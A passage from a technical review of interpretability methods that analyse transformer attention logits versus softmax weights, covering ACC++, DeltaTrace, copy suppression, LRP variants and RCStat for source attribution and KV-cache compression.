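There are no cross terms, so a head of dimension 64 gives 64 terms instead of one for every pairing of features. Franco and Crovella applied this decomposition to GPT-2 small (*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, 2024), after adding a constant dimension to the residual stream so that W includes the biases. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. When a head put more than half of its attention on one token, 20 or fewer of the 64 terms usually accounted for the logit, and often only two or three did. In one example, the logit was 28.1 before scaling and about 3.5 after, and the attention weight was 0.83.

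The number of terms matched what researchers already knew about the heads. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one term, while a head that looks for repetitions of the same word used many, presumably because it has to compare words in every respect. Franco and Crovella removed the few relevant components from the output of an earlier head, which changed the residual stream by less than 1 per cent in length. In nearly all the connections they tested, this made the model worse at naming the recipient, and strengthening the components made it better.

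A short list of terms is most useful if each direction corresponds to a feature. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when that should happen. They considered a head that must attend exactly when one feature is present in the query token and another in the key token. They proved that the best possible W for this head has a single pair of singular vectors, and that these point along the two features if the model's features spread evenly in all directions. The proof relies on shift invariance. In small trained models, the alignment also held for 20 pairs of features at once. Features in GPT-2 do not spread evenly, but when Franco and colleagues distorted their artificial features to a similar degree, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. When a head had to detect more pairs than it had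 dimensions, the least important pairs shared a single direction, and the head could confuse them.

The evidence from language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true features. If singular vectors match features, a few terms should account for a logit whenever only a few relevant features are present. Franco and colleagues tested this on "relative" logits, where a token's relative logit is its logit minus the average logit of the other tokens. For a row of m tokens, this equals the row-centred logit multiplied by m/(m − 1), so any offset shared by the whole row cancels. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms typically sufficed in the heads they examined, and the number fell during training. The pattern disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the strengths, so it can't be explained by W having a few dominant strengths alone.

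These results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not establish it. Some heads did not show the pattern clearly. The count also stops once the largest positive terms reach the total, so it can leave out large terms that cancel each other. For example, terms of 5, 4 and −4 would count as one term, because the first already equals the total. The same group's attention-causal communication (ACC) method tests such components by intervening on them.

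In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a small language model into many simple pieces, instead of using autoencoder features or singular vectors. The pieces are trained so that only a few are necessary on any given text. A logit is then a sum over pairs of a query piece and a key piece. One attention layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces. One pair in that layer is active on nearly every token and gives recent tokens higher logits in several heads at once. Removing its query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended there, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. When the researchers subtracted only this pair's contribution from the logits, the attention to recent tokens vanished. Subtracting the contribution tests a pairing more directly than scaling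 a feature does.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated the logit that each pair of autoencoder features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models would produce in the next layer. The calculation doesn't require any text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average logit was negative in nearly every layer. Liu and Deng attribute this to shift invariance and don't conclude that the features repel each other. The negative average also agrees with the finding of Chen and colleagues that the average query and the average key in that model point in nearly opposite directions.

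Because raw logits don't show which feature would dominate attention, Liu and Deng also applied a softmax to each feature's row, as if every feature in the dictionary were a competing token. No real text produces such a row, but interventions supported the results. They looked for features that concentrate at least 95 per cent of this simulated attention on ten others. Removing one of these features from a real text changed the row of weights in the predicted head more than removing a comparable feature did, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 depending on the model and layer. For features that attract attention from many others, the factor was 9 to 37.

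### Rotary encoding and the choice of features

In a model with rotary encoding, the matrix between the two residual-stream vectors depends on the distance t between the tokens:

s(i, j) = x(i) · W(t) x(j) / √d

For any given pair of tokens the distance is fixed, so the logit is still an exact sum of feature interactions. But the same two features contribute different amounts at different distances. Suppose their interaction lies entirely in one pair of dimensions that turns by 0.4 radians per token, and contributes 3 at distance 0. It then contributes almost nothing at distance 4 and about −3 at distance 8. In dimensions that turn slowly, the contribution hardly changes. A description such as "this head matches aunts with aunts" may therefore hold only over a certain range of distances.

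Rotary encoding makes the interaction terms less general, but they are still meaningful. Kamath and colleagues leave the role of position in the "Aunt Sally" prompt to future work. Bushnaq and colleagues include the rotation in their formula and find that some feature pairs depend strongly on distance while others barely do. Besides the pair that favours recent tokens, they describe one that directs attention to punctuation and line breaks further back. In an artificial model with rotary encoding, Franco and colleagues find that features still align with the singular vectors of W(0). Features that don't depend on position are in slowly rotating dimensions, and a feature pair that does is in a faster one.

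A more basic problem is that the same logit can be split exactly in many ways. Suppose the query is (1, 1), the key is (3, 1), W is the identity, and there is no scaling. The logit is 4, which splits into 3 and 1 along the original axes, or into 4 and 0 if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. Both sums are exact, but there appear to be two reasons for the match in the first split and only one in the second. The fact that a set of terms adds up to the logit is therefore no evidence that the model uses those terms.

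Lee and colleagues caution that their method finds whatever property the researcher builds into the positive and negative pairs. In their artificial task, a head with enough dimensions treated each component of a code as a separate feature, although they had defined the whole code as one feature. Luger and colleagues found the opposite in the head that selects multiple-choice answers. Autoencoder features for a correct answer and for other kinds of relevant content are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. A list of separate feature pairs could make this head appear to have many unrelated jobs when it may have only one.

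Some checks don't depend on the features. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of W tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, which supports the idea that concordance heads respond to matches and discordance heads to mismatches. Interventions also help, because a split into the wrong directions should predict the effects of interventions poorly. Random directions did much worse in the experiments of Lee and colleagues and of Franco and Crovella, but they are an easy baseline to beat. None of these studies compares autoencoder features, contrastive directions and singular vectors on the same heads and prompts.

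## Intervention studies: when a change in a logit changes the attention

Splitting a logit into feature terms shows what raised it, but removing a term that adds 3 to the logit can take away most of a token's attention in one row and barely affect it in another. Researchers who intervene on attention therefore have to decide how to treat the softmax. Some replace it with a linear approximation, some compute it exactly, and some ignore it by holding the attention weights fixed.

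### How a weight responds to a logit

The approximation from the last comparison of heads, a(1 − a)Δs, comes from differentiating the log weight, which is the logit minus the log-normaliser. When the logit of some token l rises slightly, the log-normaliser rises at the rate exp s(l) / Σ exp s, which is just a(l). The log weight of token j therefore changes at the rate 1 − a(j) when its own logit rises, and at the rate −a(l) when another token's does. Multiplying both by a(j) gives the rates for the weight itself:

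∂a(j)/∂s(j) = a(j) · (1 − a(j))

∂a(j)/∂s(l) = −a(j) · a(l)

The negative cross terms mean that raising one logit lowers the other weights in the row. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising the first logit by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to the first weight and subtracts about 0.015 from the second and 0.010 from the third. The second and third weights shrink in proportion to their size, so their ratio stays at three to two.

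At a weight of 0.5 the slope is 0.25, and at 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. A weight in this flat region is saturated. Slopes only describe small changes, however, and larger ones can reverse the comparison:

| Change in the token's logit | New weight, starting from 0.5 | New weight, starting from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.996 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.973 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.831 |
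| −6 | 0.002 | 0.197 |

Lowering the logit by 1 reduces the first token's weight by about 14 times as much as the second's. Lowering it by 6 reduces the second token's weight by 0.79 and the first's by only 0.50, because the first started with less weight. Extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives the wrong loss for both tokens at the larger drop. The estimate is 0.06 for the second token, which is saturated, and 1.5 for the first, which would leave the first with a negative weight.

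Saturation also misleads researchers who remove one component at a time. Suppose two earlier heads each add 4 to a token's logit lead over its only competitor. The token has a weight of 0.9997 with both heads, 0.982 with either one and 0.5 with neither. Each removal lowers the weight by less than 0.02, so both heads look unimportant, though together they account for half of the attention. Each removal also lowers the logit lead by 4, which is closer to the truth here. But logits can overstate each head's importance when the lead is larger than necessary. If six heads each added 4, removing any one would still lower the lead by 4, though the model could lose any four of them and the token would still have a weight of 0.9997.

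An analyst can avoid saturation without the logits by using the log-odds of the attention weight. When only one token's logit changes, the log-odds of its weight change by the same amount, whatever the starting weight. The log of the weight a avoids saturation only partly, because its slope with respect to the logit is 1 − a. It responds almost fully when a is small but hardly at all when a is near 1. In bfloat16, a weight of 0.9997 rounds to 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. Summing the other tokens' weights gives a more accurate value for 1 − a.

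### An exact rule for large changes

Attribution patching quickly estimates the effect of replacing an activation by multiplying the change in the activation by a gradient. It can therefore miss a query or key that matters when the attention is saturated. AtP*, a refinement from 2024, recomputes the softmax with the changed queries or keys instead of using the gradient at that step.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces gradients with slopes that are exact for changes of any size. It measures how much each token of a prompt supported or opposed a given response. It runs the model twice with the same response, once on the original prompt and once with the tokens in question replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. It then divides the difference between the response's two log-probabilities among the tokens by working backward through the model. At each operation, it uses the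 slope of the secant, the straight line between the two runs, where ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at a single point.

For the softmax, the rule needs the logarithmic mean of each token's weights in the two runs, a₀ and a₁:

ℓ(j) = (a₁(j) − a₀(j)) / (log a₁(j) − log a₀(j))

This number always lies between the two weights. It converts a change in the log weight into a change in the weight. The change in the log weight is the change in the token's logit minus the change in the log-normaliser. All the changes in the weights must add up to zero, and this determines the change in the log-normaliser: it is the average change in the logits, with each token counted in proportion to its ℓ. The exact rule is therefore

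Δa(j) = ℓ(j) · (Δs(j) − Σ ℓ(l) Δs(l) / Σ ℓ(l))

When the two runs are nearly the same, ℓ approaches the attention weight and the rule becomes the ordinary derivative. A constant added to every logit in a row cancels, as it does in softmax.

In the last line of the table, if the saturated token has one competitor, the logarithmic means are 0.491 for the token and 0.181 for the competitor. The average change in the logits is then −4.39, and the rule gives 0.491 × (−6 + 4.39), or −0.79, which is the true change. The secant slope is 0.13 per unit of logit, 13 times the gradient.

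A head's output multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both change between the runs. Liang and colleagues split the joint effect of the two changes equally between weights and values, but other splits would also add up to the exact total.

DeltaTrace was tested on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The tokens that each method ranked highest were masked in 20 steps to measure how quickly the response became less likely. Of the seven methods compared, DeltaTrace made the likelihood fall fastest on 10 tasks. Its largest gain over FlashTrace, an earlier method that traces importance through a multi-token response, was on mathematics problems, where the deletion score was 0.232 against 0.349 (lower is better). FlashTrace did better than DeltaTrace on the three tasks that require looking up several keys at once, but not on those that require several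 values for one key. These tests compare complete methods, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the softmax rule.

### Tracing causes with and without the softmax

In intervention research, the closest test of logits against weights compares two versions of attention-causal communication (ACC), Franco and Crovella's method. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) presents the second version, ACC++. Both versions start from a head that attends strongly from one token to another and search for the earlier components that caused this.

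The search begins with the singular value decomposition described in the previous section, which gives a head of dimension 64 up to 64 pairs of directions. Whatever an earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate cause of the head's attention to a given token. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has about 118 earlier components (nine layers of 12 heads and one feed-forward block, plus the input embedding), so it has about 7,500 candidates. The goal is a small set of candidates without which the head would not have attended to the token. Repeating the search on the components it finds, layer by layer, produces a graph of causes that ends at the input.

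The original ACC evaluated candidates by their effect on "relative attention", the relative logit from the previous section. This measure is linear, so each candidate has a fixed share and the shares add up. Because the measure excludes the row offset, the comparison with ACC++ tests centred logits against weights, and raw logits would probably have done worse.

ACC++ still splits the logits into contributions, but it evaluates the candidates by their effect on the actual attention weight. It first tabulates c(i, l), the contribution of each candidate i to the logit of each token l in the row. It then scores the candidates with integrated gradients, a technique that averages a slope along a path instead of taking it at one point. The path multiplies the whole row of logits by a number t that rises from 0 to 1, so it starts with uniform attention and ends with the real weights. For a token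 j, the score of candidate i is

∫ a(j; t) · (c(i, j) − Σ c(i, l) a(l; t)) dt

where a(l; t) is the weight of token l at point t on the path. The sum inside the brackets is the candidate's average contribution to the row, with each token counted by its weight. A candidate that raises every logit equally therefore scores zero. A candidate that raises the target's logit also scores low if it raises a strong competitor's logit just as much. Because the path passes through rows that are not saturated, a candidate can score well even if the final weight is close to 1.

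ACC++ then removes the highest-scoring candidates one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The threshold has to account for row length, so ACC++ sets it at 2.5 divided by the number of visible tokens, which is 2.5 times an equal share. Franco and colleagues chose 2.5 because the distribution of weights, once multiplied by row length, bends at about that value in all three models they studied.

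A row of 20 tokens, in which one token's logit is 6 above all the others, illustrates what the softmax adds. The token has a weight of 0.955, and the threshold is 0.125. As ACC++ removes contributions, the lead shrinks:

| Lead over the other 19 tokens | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.742 | 0.514 | 0.280 | 0.125 | 0.050 |

The search can stop when the lead has fallen to about 1. A linear scale counts each of the six units equally, even though removing the first lowers the weight by 0.07 and removing the fourth lowers it by 0.23. The linear scale also doesn't show when the head has stopped attending. Franco and colleagues say the linear measure typically selected more components or directions than necessary.

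Franco and colleagues repeated the tasks of the ACC study on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. On average, the ACC++ graphs had fewer nodes and edges than the ACC graphs, but they accounted for the models' behaviour about as well. Most of the causes ACC++ found used only one direction. When Franco and colleagues removed or strengthened these causes, the models' ability to name the recipient of a gift changed substantially, while random causes had much weaker effects. These edits barely altered the length or direction of the residual stream.

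This is good evidence that ACC++ is the better method, but weaker evidence about the softmax, because Franco and colleagues changed several things at once. ACC searched for a small subspace together with the components that write into it, whereas ACC++ searches for individual candidates. ACC++ also uses a new scoring rule and treats biases and rotary encoding differently. Their comparison replaces one complete procedure with the other, so it can't separate the effect of the softmax from the effects of the other changes. Testing a version of ACC++ that scored candidates by relative logits, with nothing else changed, would isolate the softmax's effect.

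ACC++ computes its scores once, for the original row, and keeps them while the row changes. Franco and colleagues also tried recomputing the scores after each removal, which should follow the softmax more closely, but this produced worse graphs. That suggests that following the softmax accurately isn't the whole explanation.

The graphs also show that an attention weight reveals little about its cause. In GPT-2 small, head L9H9 attends to the recipient's name and copies it to the output. Franco and colleagues traced this head on sentences that introduce the recipient first and on sentences that introduce the giver first. It behaved the same way in both, but the signals that directed it pointed in partly opposite directions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and another head writes the same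 feature on the final "to". When the recipient comes first, L9H9 can't use this cue and relies on more general signs of parallel structure. Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive because a language model wrote them.

### Explaining a difference between two logits

The difference between two logits avoids some of these complications because it is still a sum of terms and also determines the ratio of the two weights exactly. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses a logit difference to study a different head in GPT-2 small, L10H7. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's probability. For example, it makes the model less likely to continue "All's fair in love and" with a second "love".

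McDougall and colleagues examined sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go to a store and Mary then gives something away, and which break off just before the recipient's name. L10H7 attends from the last word to "John" more than to the first "Mary". They wrote the difference between the two logits as

Δs = q · (k(John) − k(Mary)) / √d

and split the query and the difference between the keys into the contributions of earlier components. The largest terms paired the outputs of two heads that copy "John", L9H6 and L9H9, with the output of the first feed-forward block on the key side. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which the head responds to a prediction that other heads have already made.

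If L10H7 only detected the predicted word, the relevant part of the query should lie along the direction that represents "John" in the model's output. In a finer split, McDougall and colleagues separated the part of the query along this direction from the rest. The rest contributed slightly more to the logit difference for both copying heads, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

They then returned to the attention weights to measure how much their explanation left out. In the texts where L10H7 was most useful, they took the two tokens it attended to most and kept only the part of each key that represents the token's identity. The weight on these tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. With a richer version of the key, which the model computed without attending to other words in the context, the median fall was 0.06. When they rebuilt the head's attention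 using only the predicted word's direction in the query, they preserved 25 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Including similar words, and fitting a scale and an offset for each word in the vocabulary, raised this to 61 per cent.

The logit difference identified the components that directed the attention, and recomputing the weights showed that the simplest explanation of their signal was incomplete. Both measurements were needed because a term can dominate a logit difference and still leave much of the attention weight unexplained.

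Intervening on these heads also changes what later heads do. If a researcher removes the heads that copy "John", L10H7 has less to suppress, so it attends to "John" less and lowers the probability of "John" less. McDougall and colleagues estimate that L10H7 and a similar head account for 39 per cent of the model's recovery after such a removal. The change in the final answer therefore understates the removed heads' original effect.

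When an intervention changes both the query and the key, DeltaTrace splits the logit change between them. Each one's part is its own change multiplied by the average of the other over the two runs. For example, with one-component vectors and no scaling, if the query goes from 1 to 3 and the key from 2 to 4, the logit rises by 10, from 2 to 12. The query's part is 2 × 3 = 6 and the key's part is 2 × 2 = 4.

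Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, analysed how the key contributes to such changes. Without changing the text, they added a vector representing some concept to a model's activations at one of ten marked tokens, and asked the model which token, if any, they had altered. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right token in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten.

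In each model, Zou and colleagues found sets of 32 "gate heads" that influence whether the model reports any change. Concepts that the models located more easily produced larger changes in the gate heads' logits. This seems to be more because the changes in the keys were better aligned with the heads' queries than because of their lengths, which differed less, but the evidence is correlational. Zou and colleagues also removed a few leading components from the gate heads' outputs, which made the models report a position less often, but this tests the effect of those outputs rather than what raised the logits.

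Zou and colleagues intervened directly on the attention weights in one or two later "router heads", which help select the position to report. These heads normally attend to the token just after the altered one. When their attention was redirected to the token after a different candidate, that candidate became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma-3-12B. The redirected weights changed the answer even though the altered activation had not moved.

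### Blocking a token and zeroing its weight

Researchers can stop a head from attending to a token by blocking or zeroing it. Blocking sets the token's logit to minus infinity before the softmax, which then redistributes its weight to the other tokens. Zeroing sets the token's weight to 0 after the softmax and leaves the other weights unchanged. For example, if a row has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first token changes them to 0, 0.75 and 0.25, while zeroing it changes them to 0, 0.3 and 0.1.

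To see what this does to the head's output, write a for the token's weight, v for its value vector and m for the average of the other value vectors, using their rescaled weights. The original output is a·v + (1 − a)·m. Blocking changes it to m and zeroing to (1 − a)·m, so the changes in the output are

blocking: a · (m − v)

zeroing: −a · v

Both changes are proportional to the token's weight, and the token's logit matters only through that weight. But the effect of blocking also depends on how the token's value vector differs from those of its competitors, whose value vectors don't affect the change from zeroing. If all the tokens in an attention row have the same value vector, blocking one of them has no effect even if it has 60 per cent of the attention, whereas zeroing it removes 60 per cent of the output.

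Zeroing an attention weight after the softmax and blocking the token by setting its logit to minus infinity differ most for an attention sink. If a sink has a weight of 0.97 and a value vector close to zero, zeroing its weight hardly affects the output. Blocking it multiplies every other weight by 1 / 0.03, so the output grows by a factor of about 33. Researchers could therefore conclude that the sink does nothing or that it is essential, depending on the intervention they used, and each conclusion would be right for that intervention. For a token with a weight of 0.05, blocking raises the other weights by only about 5 per cent.

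Blocking a token before the softmax seems the better test of what a head would do if it could not attend to that token, because the softmax can produce the resulting row of weights. Zeroing the token's weight after the softmax measures what the token contributes through the head when the other weights stay the same. But in an ordinary transformer, the remaining weights then sum to less than 1, which the later layers were not trained on.

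A finite change to the logit falls between these cases. Lowering the logit by 3 reduces the weight from 0.6 to 0.07, and the softmax redistributes the difference to the other tokens, as it does in blocking. An analyst who wants to weaken a token without strengthening its competitors has to edit the weight instead of the logit.

### Holding the weights constant

Blocking every token of a text in turn takes one run of the model per token, so researchers look for approximations that take less compute. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the model's output score backward, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs. One version, AttnLRP, gives half of a head's share of the score to the value vectors and half to the attention weights, then passes the weights' half through the softmax to the logits, queries and keys. An older version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives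 the head's whole share to the value vectors.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares AttnLRP and CP-LRP with a leave-one-out test in a BERT model trained to classify film reviews. On short texts from the SST dataset, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On the longer reviews of the IMDB dataset, it was 0.25 and 0.26. Switching individual layers between the two rules showed that treating attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and later layers.

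The SST result is surprising. The leave-one-out test removes a token with the attention mask, which blocks it before the softmax and so changes all the other weights in its row. A method that treats the weights as constants can't represent that redistribution, yet it predicted the outcome better than a method designed to represent it.

You and colleagues suggest two faults in the way AttnLRP handles the softmax. Equal logits still produce nonzero weights, so the method can spread relevance over tokens whose removal would make no difference. The rule is also a first-order approximation, which fails for an intervention as large as removing a token. A further problem is visible in the formula. If R(a) is the relevance that reaches a weight, the logit receives

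R(s(j)) = s(j) · (R(a(j)) − a(j) · Σ R(a(l)))

The rule multiplies by the raw logit, so the result depends on the row offset. Suppose a row has two tokens with equal logits, so each weight is 0.5, and the first weight receives a relevance of 1 while the second receives 0. If both logits are 0, the rule assigns them no relevance. If both are 10, it assigns them 5 and −5. Part of this dependence may cancel when the method passes the relevance on to the queries and keys, but a measure of influence shouldn't introduce it at all.

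The comparison doesn't isolate the softmax, because CP-LRP also drops the equal split between weights and values. You et al. prove that this kind of split can make relevance depend on the order of multiplication, even without a softmax. For the product of 2, 3 and 4, it gives the first number a relevance of 6 or 12, depending on which pair the network multiplies first. The advantage of constant weights also depends on the measure. You et al. compared removing the most relevant tokens first with removing the least relevant first. On this test, AttnLRP scored slightly higher on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and CP-LRP scored higher on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36).

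DeltaTrace also passes credit through the softmax, but it uses the exact rule for finite changes. It had a better deletion score than AttnLRP on 12 of the 13 tasks that Liang and colleagues tried. You and colleagues used different models and tasks, and other parts of the methods also differ. Still, the two results together suggest that the first-order approximation does more harm than tracing influence through the logits.

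## A direct comparison in source attribution and cache compression

Few studies compare attention logits and attention weights on the same task. Mahapatra and colleagues do so with RCStat, a method that uses unscaled logits to trace an answer to its source and to decide which stored keys and values a model can drop. The logits did better in both tasks. Mahapatra and colleagues attribute this to the softmax suppressing useful information, but the experiments don't rule out other explanations.

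### How far prompt logits exceed the rest

RCStat divides a text into a prompt and the tokens generated after it. Generated tokens attend both to the prompt and to each other, and their logits with each other tend to be higher, partly because of the position encoding. RCStat uses these higher logits as a baseline. For one head, let X be the logit between a random generated token and a random prompt token. Let Y be the logit between a random generated token and either itself or an earlier generated token. The measure, which Mahapatra and colleagues call relative contextualization, is

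Z = max(X − Y, 0)

A head's score is the average of Z. For example, if the prompt logits are 1 and 5 and the generated logits are 2 and 4, the four possible pairs give Z values of 0, 0, 3 and 1, so the score is 1.

Comparing every pair is slow. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 100, each head has about 505 million pairs of logits to compare. Mahapatra and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound. Z is the length of the stretch of the number line that lies above Y and below X, and a point t falls in that stretch only if Y ≤ t and X > t. The probability that both hold can't exceed the smaller of the two separate probabilities, so

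average of Z ≤ ∫ min(P(Y ≤ t), P(X > t)) dt

On a graph, this is the area that lies under both probability curves. In the example, the smaller probability is one half between 2 and 5 and zero elsewhere, so the bound is 1.5. That would be the true average if 5 were always paired with 2, and 1 with 4. The longer example has about 105,000 logits, and computing the area only requires sorting them.

Replacing the minimum with a product gives the exact average for independent draws and takes the same amount of computation, which Mahapatra and colleagues don't mention. In the example, the product is 0.25 between 2 and 4 and 0.5 between 4 and 5, so the average is 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. The bound therefore saves no time over the exact score, and it may rank heads differently.

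As a first check, they compared two texts in Llama 3.2-3B. One described a village festival and ended with a question about it, and the other described programming languages and ended with a question about terraforming Mars. The bound exceeded 1.5 in 130 heads for the first text and in 12 for the second. This fits the idea that the measure detects use of the prompt, but the texts also differ in length and subject. Putting the same question after both texts would have been a better test.

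### Tracing an answer to its source

For attribution, RCStat scores every head on the whole text and keeps the highest-scoring ones. These heads then vote on which passage of the prompt best accounts for a given part of the answer. According to the method description, each head votes using the same logit measure that was used to score the heads, computed for each passage. But the results section describes adding head selection to standard attention-based attribution, so the published accuracies may come from votes based on attention weights.

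The main test used 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1-8B. It covered 1,300 examples from QuoteSum, a set of summaries with marked sources, and 200 from VERI-GRAN, which tests attribution in answers based on documents. As a control, Mahapatra and colleagues also ranked the heads by the same measure computed from attention weights:

| Heads used | QuoteSum accuracy (%) | VERI-GRAN accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
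| All 1,024 | 90.54 | 77.91 |
| Top 20 by logits | 93.91 | 79.37 |
| Top 20 by weights | 90.03 | 71.25 |
| Bottom 20 by logits | 29.49 | 2.81 |
| Bottom 20 by weights | 35.72 | 4.69 |

Both rankings separate useful heads from useless ones, since the bottom 20 do far worse than the top 20 in each. When heads were chosen by logits, accuracy also stayed near its peak with fewer than 20, so the logit result doesn't depend on choosing exactly that number. For weights, the paper reports only the 20-head result, and another number might have worked better.

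The published accuracies come without error bars, but the sample sizes allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If each example is an independent trial, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 1.1 percentage points on QuoteSum and a little over 4 on VERI-GRAN. On QuoteSum, the logit ranking beats the weight ranking by 3.9 points and the full set of heads by 3.4. Both gaps are more than three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

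The result on VERI-GRAN is less clear. The logit ranking beats the weight ranking by 8.1 points, or 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. That calculation treats the two results as separate samples, but both methods answered the same questions. The gap is about 16 examples out of 200, and it would pass the threshold if exactly one method was right on fewer than about 69 examples. There would be about 75 such examples if the methods' errors were unrelated, but two rankings of the same model's heads probably fail on many of the same examples, so this gap is probably real too. The logit ranking's advantage over using all the heads is only 1.5 points, or about three examples, which is well within chance.

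These estimates are also approximate because the scored unit is uncertain. An accuracy of 79.37 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of examples out of 200, so accuracy must have been measured over something else, perhaps quoted passages. Counting passages would give a larger sample, but passages from the same example aren't independent.

### What the weight control leaves open

Mahapatra and colleagues conclude that logits contain more of the information that distinguishes important heads. Their control doesn't establish this, because the softmax both removes the row offset and exponentiates what remains. They did not test log weights, which would have separated the two changes.

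A constructed example shows how much the logarithm could matter. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens. Head A gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink at the start of the prompt, while head B gives 0.045 to each of 20 relevant prompt tokens, which also makes 0.9. Every other token, in the prompt or the answer, gets about 0.0001. For a single query, the measure then gives:

| Measure computed from | Head A (sink) | Head B (20 relevant tokens) |
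|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Log weights | 0.009 | 0.12 |

With weights, the score is roughly the prompt's total share of the attention divided by the number of prompt tokens, so it doesn't distinguish a head that attends to the relevant passage from one that attends to nothing useful. With log weights, the sink is 9.1 higher than the generated tokens, and each relevant token is 6.1 higher. Because there are 20 relevant tokens, head B scores 13 times as high. Scaled logits would give the same scores as log weights.

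The softmax loses nothing in this example, but the weights still fail to separate the heads. A similar effect may explain part of the gap on QuoteSum, but it can't explain all of it, because the weight ranking doesn't select only sink heads. The 20 heads it selected were still right about 90 per cent of the time.

Doubling all of a head's logits doubles its score, so the ranking favours heads with a large logit scale. This might be useful, since a larger scale also makes attention more selective. But once one token has nearly all the attention, doubling the logits still doubles the score while hardly changing the weights. If the selected heads' logits are also used for attribution, the large-scale heads contribute most to the result, because RCStat adds up the raw scores. Dividing each head's logits by their typical spread would test whether scale matters here.

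These controls would need no new model runs beyond the original ones:

| Signal used to rank heads | Logarithmic | Includes row offset | Includes full head scale | QuoteSum accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logits | yes | yes | yes | 93.91 |
| Log weights | yes | no | yes | not reported |
| Log weights divided by the head's spread | yes | no | no | not reported |
| Weights | no | no | no | 90.03 |

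If log weights reached about 94 per cent, the change of scale would explain the advantage of logits, and anyone with access to the weights could get the same advantage by taking their logarithms. If they stayed near 90, the log-normaliser, which is the difference between a logit and its log weight, would have to contribute to the advantage. The third row would then show how much of the remaining success comes from favouring heads with large logits.

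### Deciding which keys and values to drop

While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, and compression methods save memory by dropping the entries the model is least likely to need. They have to guess, because the future queries don't exist yet. RCStat uses the last 8 or 16 tokens of the prompt as a stand-in for the answer. It scores each earlier prompt token by the same measure, and drops the token from a head's cache if

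token's score ≤ c × average score of the prompt tokens in that head

With c equal to 1, a token is kept only if it scores above average. The number of tokens kept therefore differs between heads, and raising c drops more of them. Doubling a head's logits doubles both sides of the inequality, so head scale doesn't distort this decision, though it might distort the ranking of heads.

Mahapatra and colleagues compared RCStat with several existing methods, of which TOVA, a method that ranks tokens by attention weight, did best. Their main measure, the value error rate, compares each head's output in the last layer with and without the dropped entries, and divides the length of the difference by the length of the original output. On meeting summaries from the QMSum dataset, of which they used 200 examples, the error rates were:

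| Model | Method | 50% dropped | 60% dropped | 70% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | TOVA | 0.2408 | 0.3103 | 0.3905 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RCStat, within rows | 0.1956 | 0.2648 | 0.3402 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RCStat, pooled | 0.1571 | 0.2295 | 0.3066 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | TOVA | 0.2177 | 0.2859 | 0.3639 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | RCStat, within rows | 0.1615 | 0.2290 | 0.3007 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | RCStat, pooled | 0.1043 | 0.2034 | 0.2836 |

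With half the cache removed, the pooled version, which is the standard one, had an error 35 per cent lower than TOVA's in the smaller model and 52 per cent lower in the larger one. RCStat also gave the best trade-off between compression and the generated text's overlap with reference answers.

However, the comparison with TOVA doesn't isolate the choice between logits and weights, because TOVA keeps the same number of tokens in every head. *KVzip* (2025) presents a compression method based on attention weights and tests it with even and uneven budgets across heads. With everything else unchanged, uneven budgets compressed better on a question-answering task with Llama 3.1-8B. For fairness, KVzip's main experiments also give the competing methods uneven budgets. RCStat's main experiments do not, so some of its lead over TOVA may come from how it divides the cache among heads.

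The error measure also covers only the last layer, while the percentage dropped covers all layers. An adaptive method could get a low error by dropping less in the last layer and more elsewhere. RCStat probably didn't benefit from this, because it drops least from high-scoring heads, which are mostly in the middle layers.

### Comparing logits from different rows

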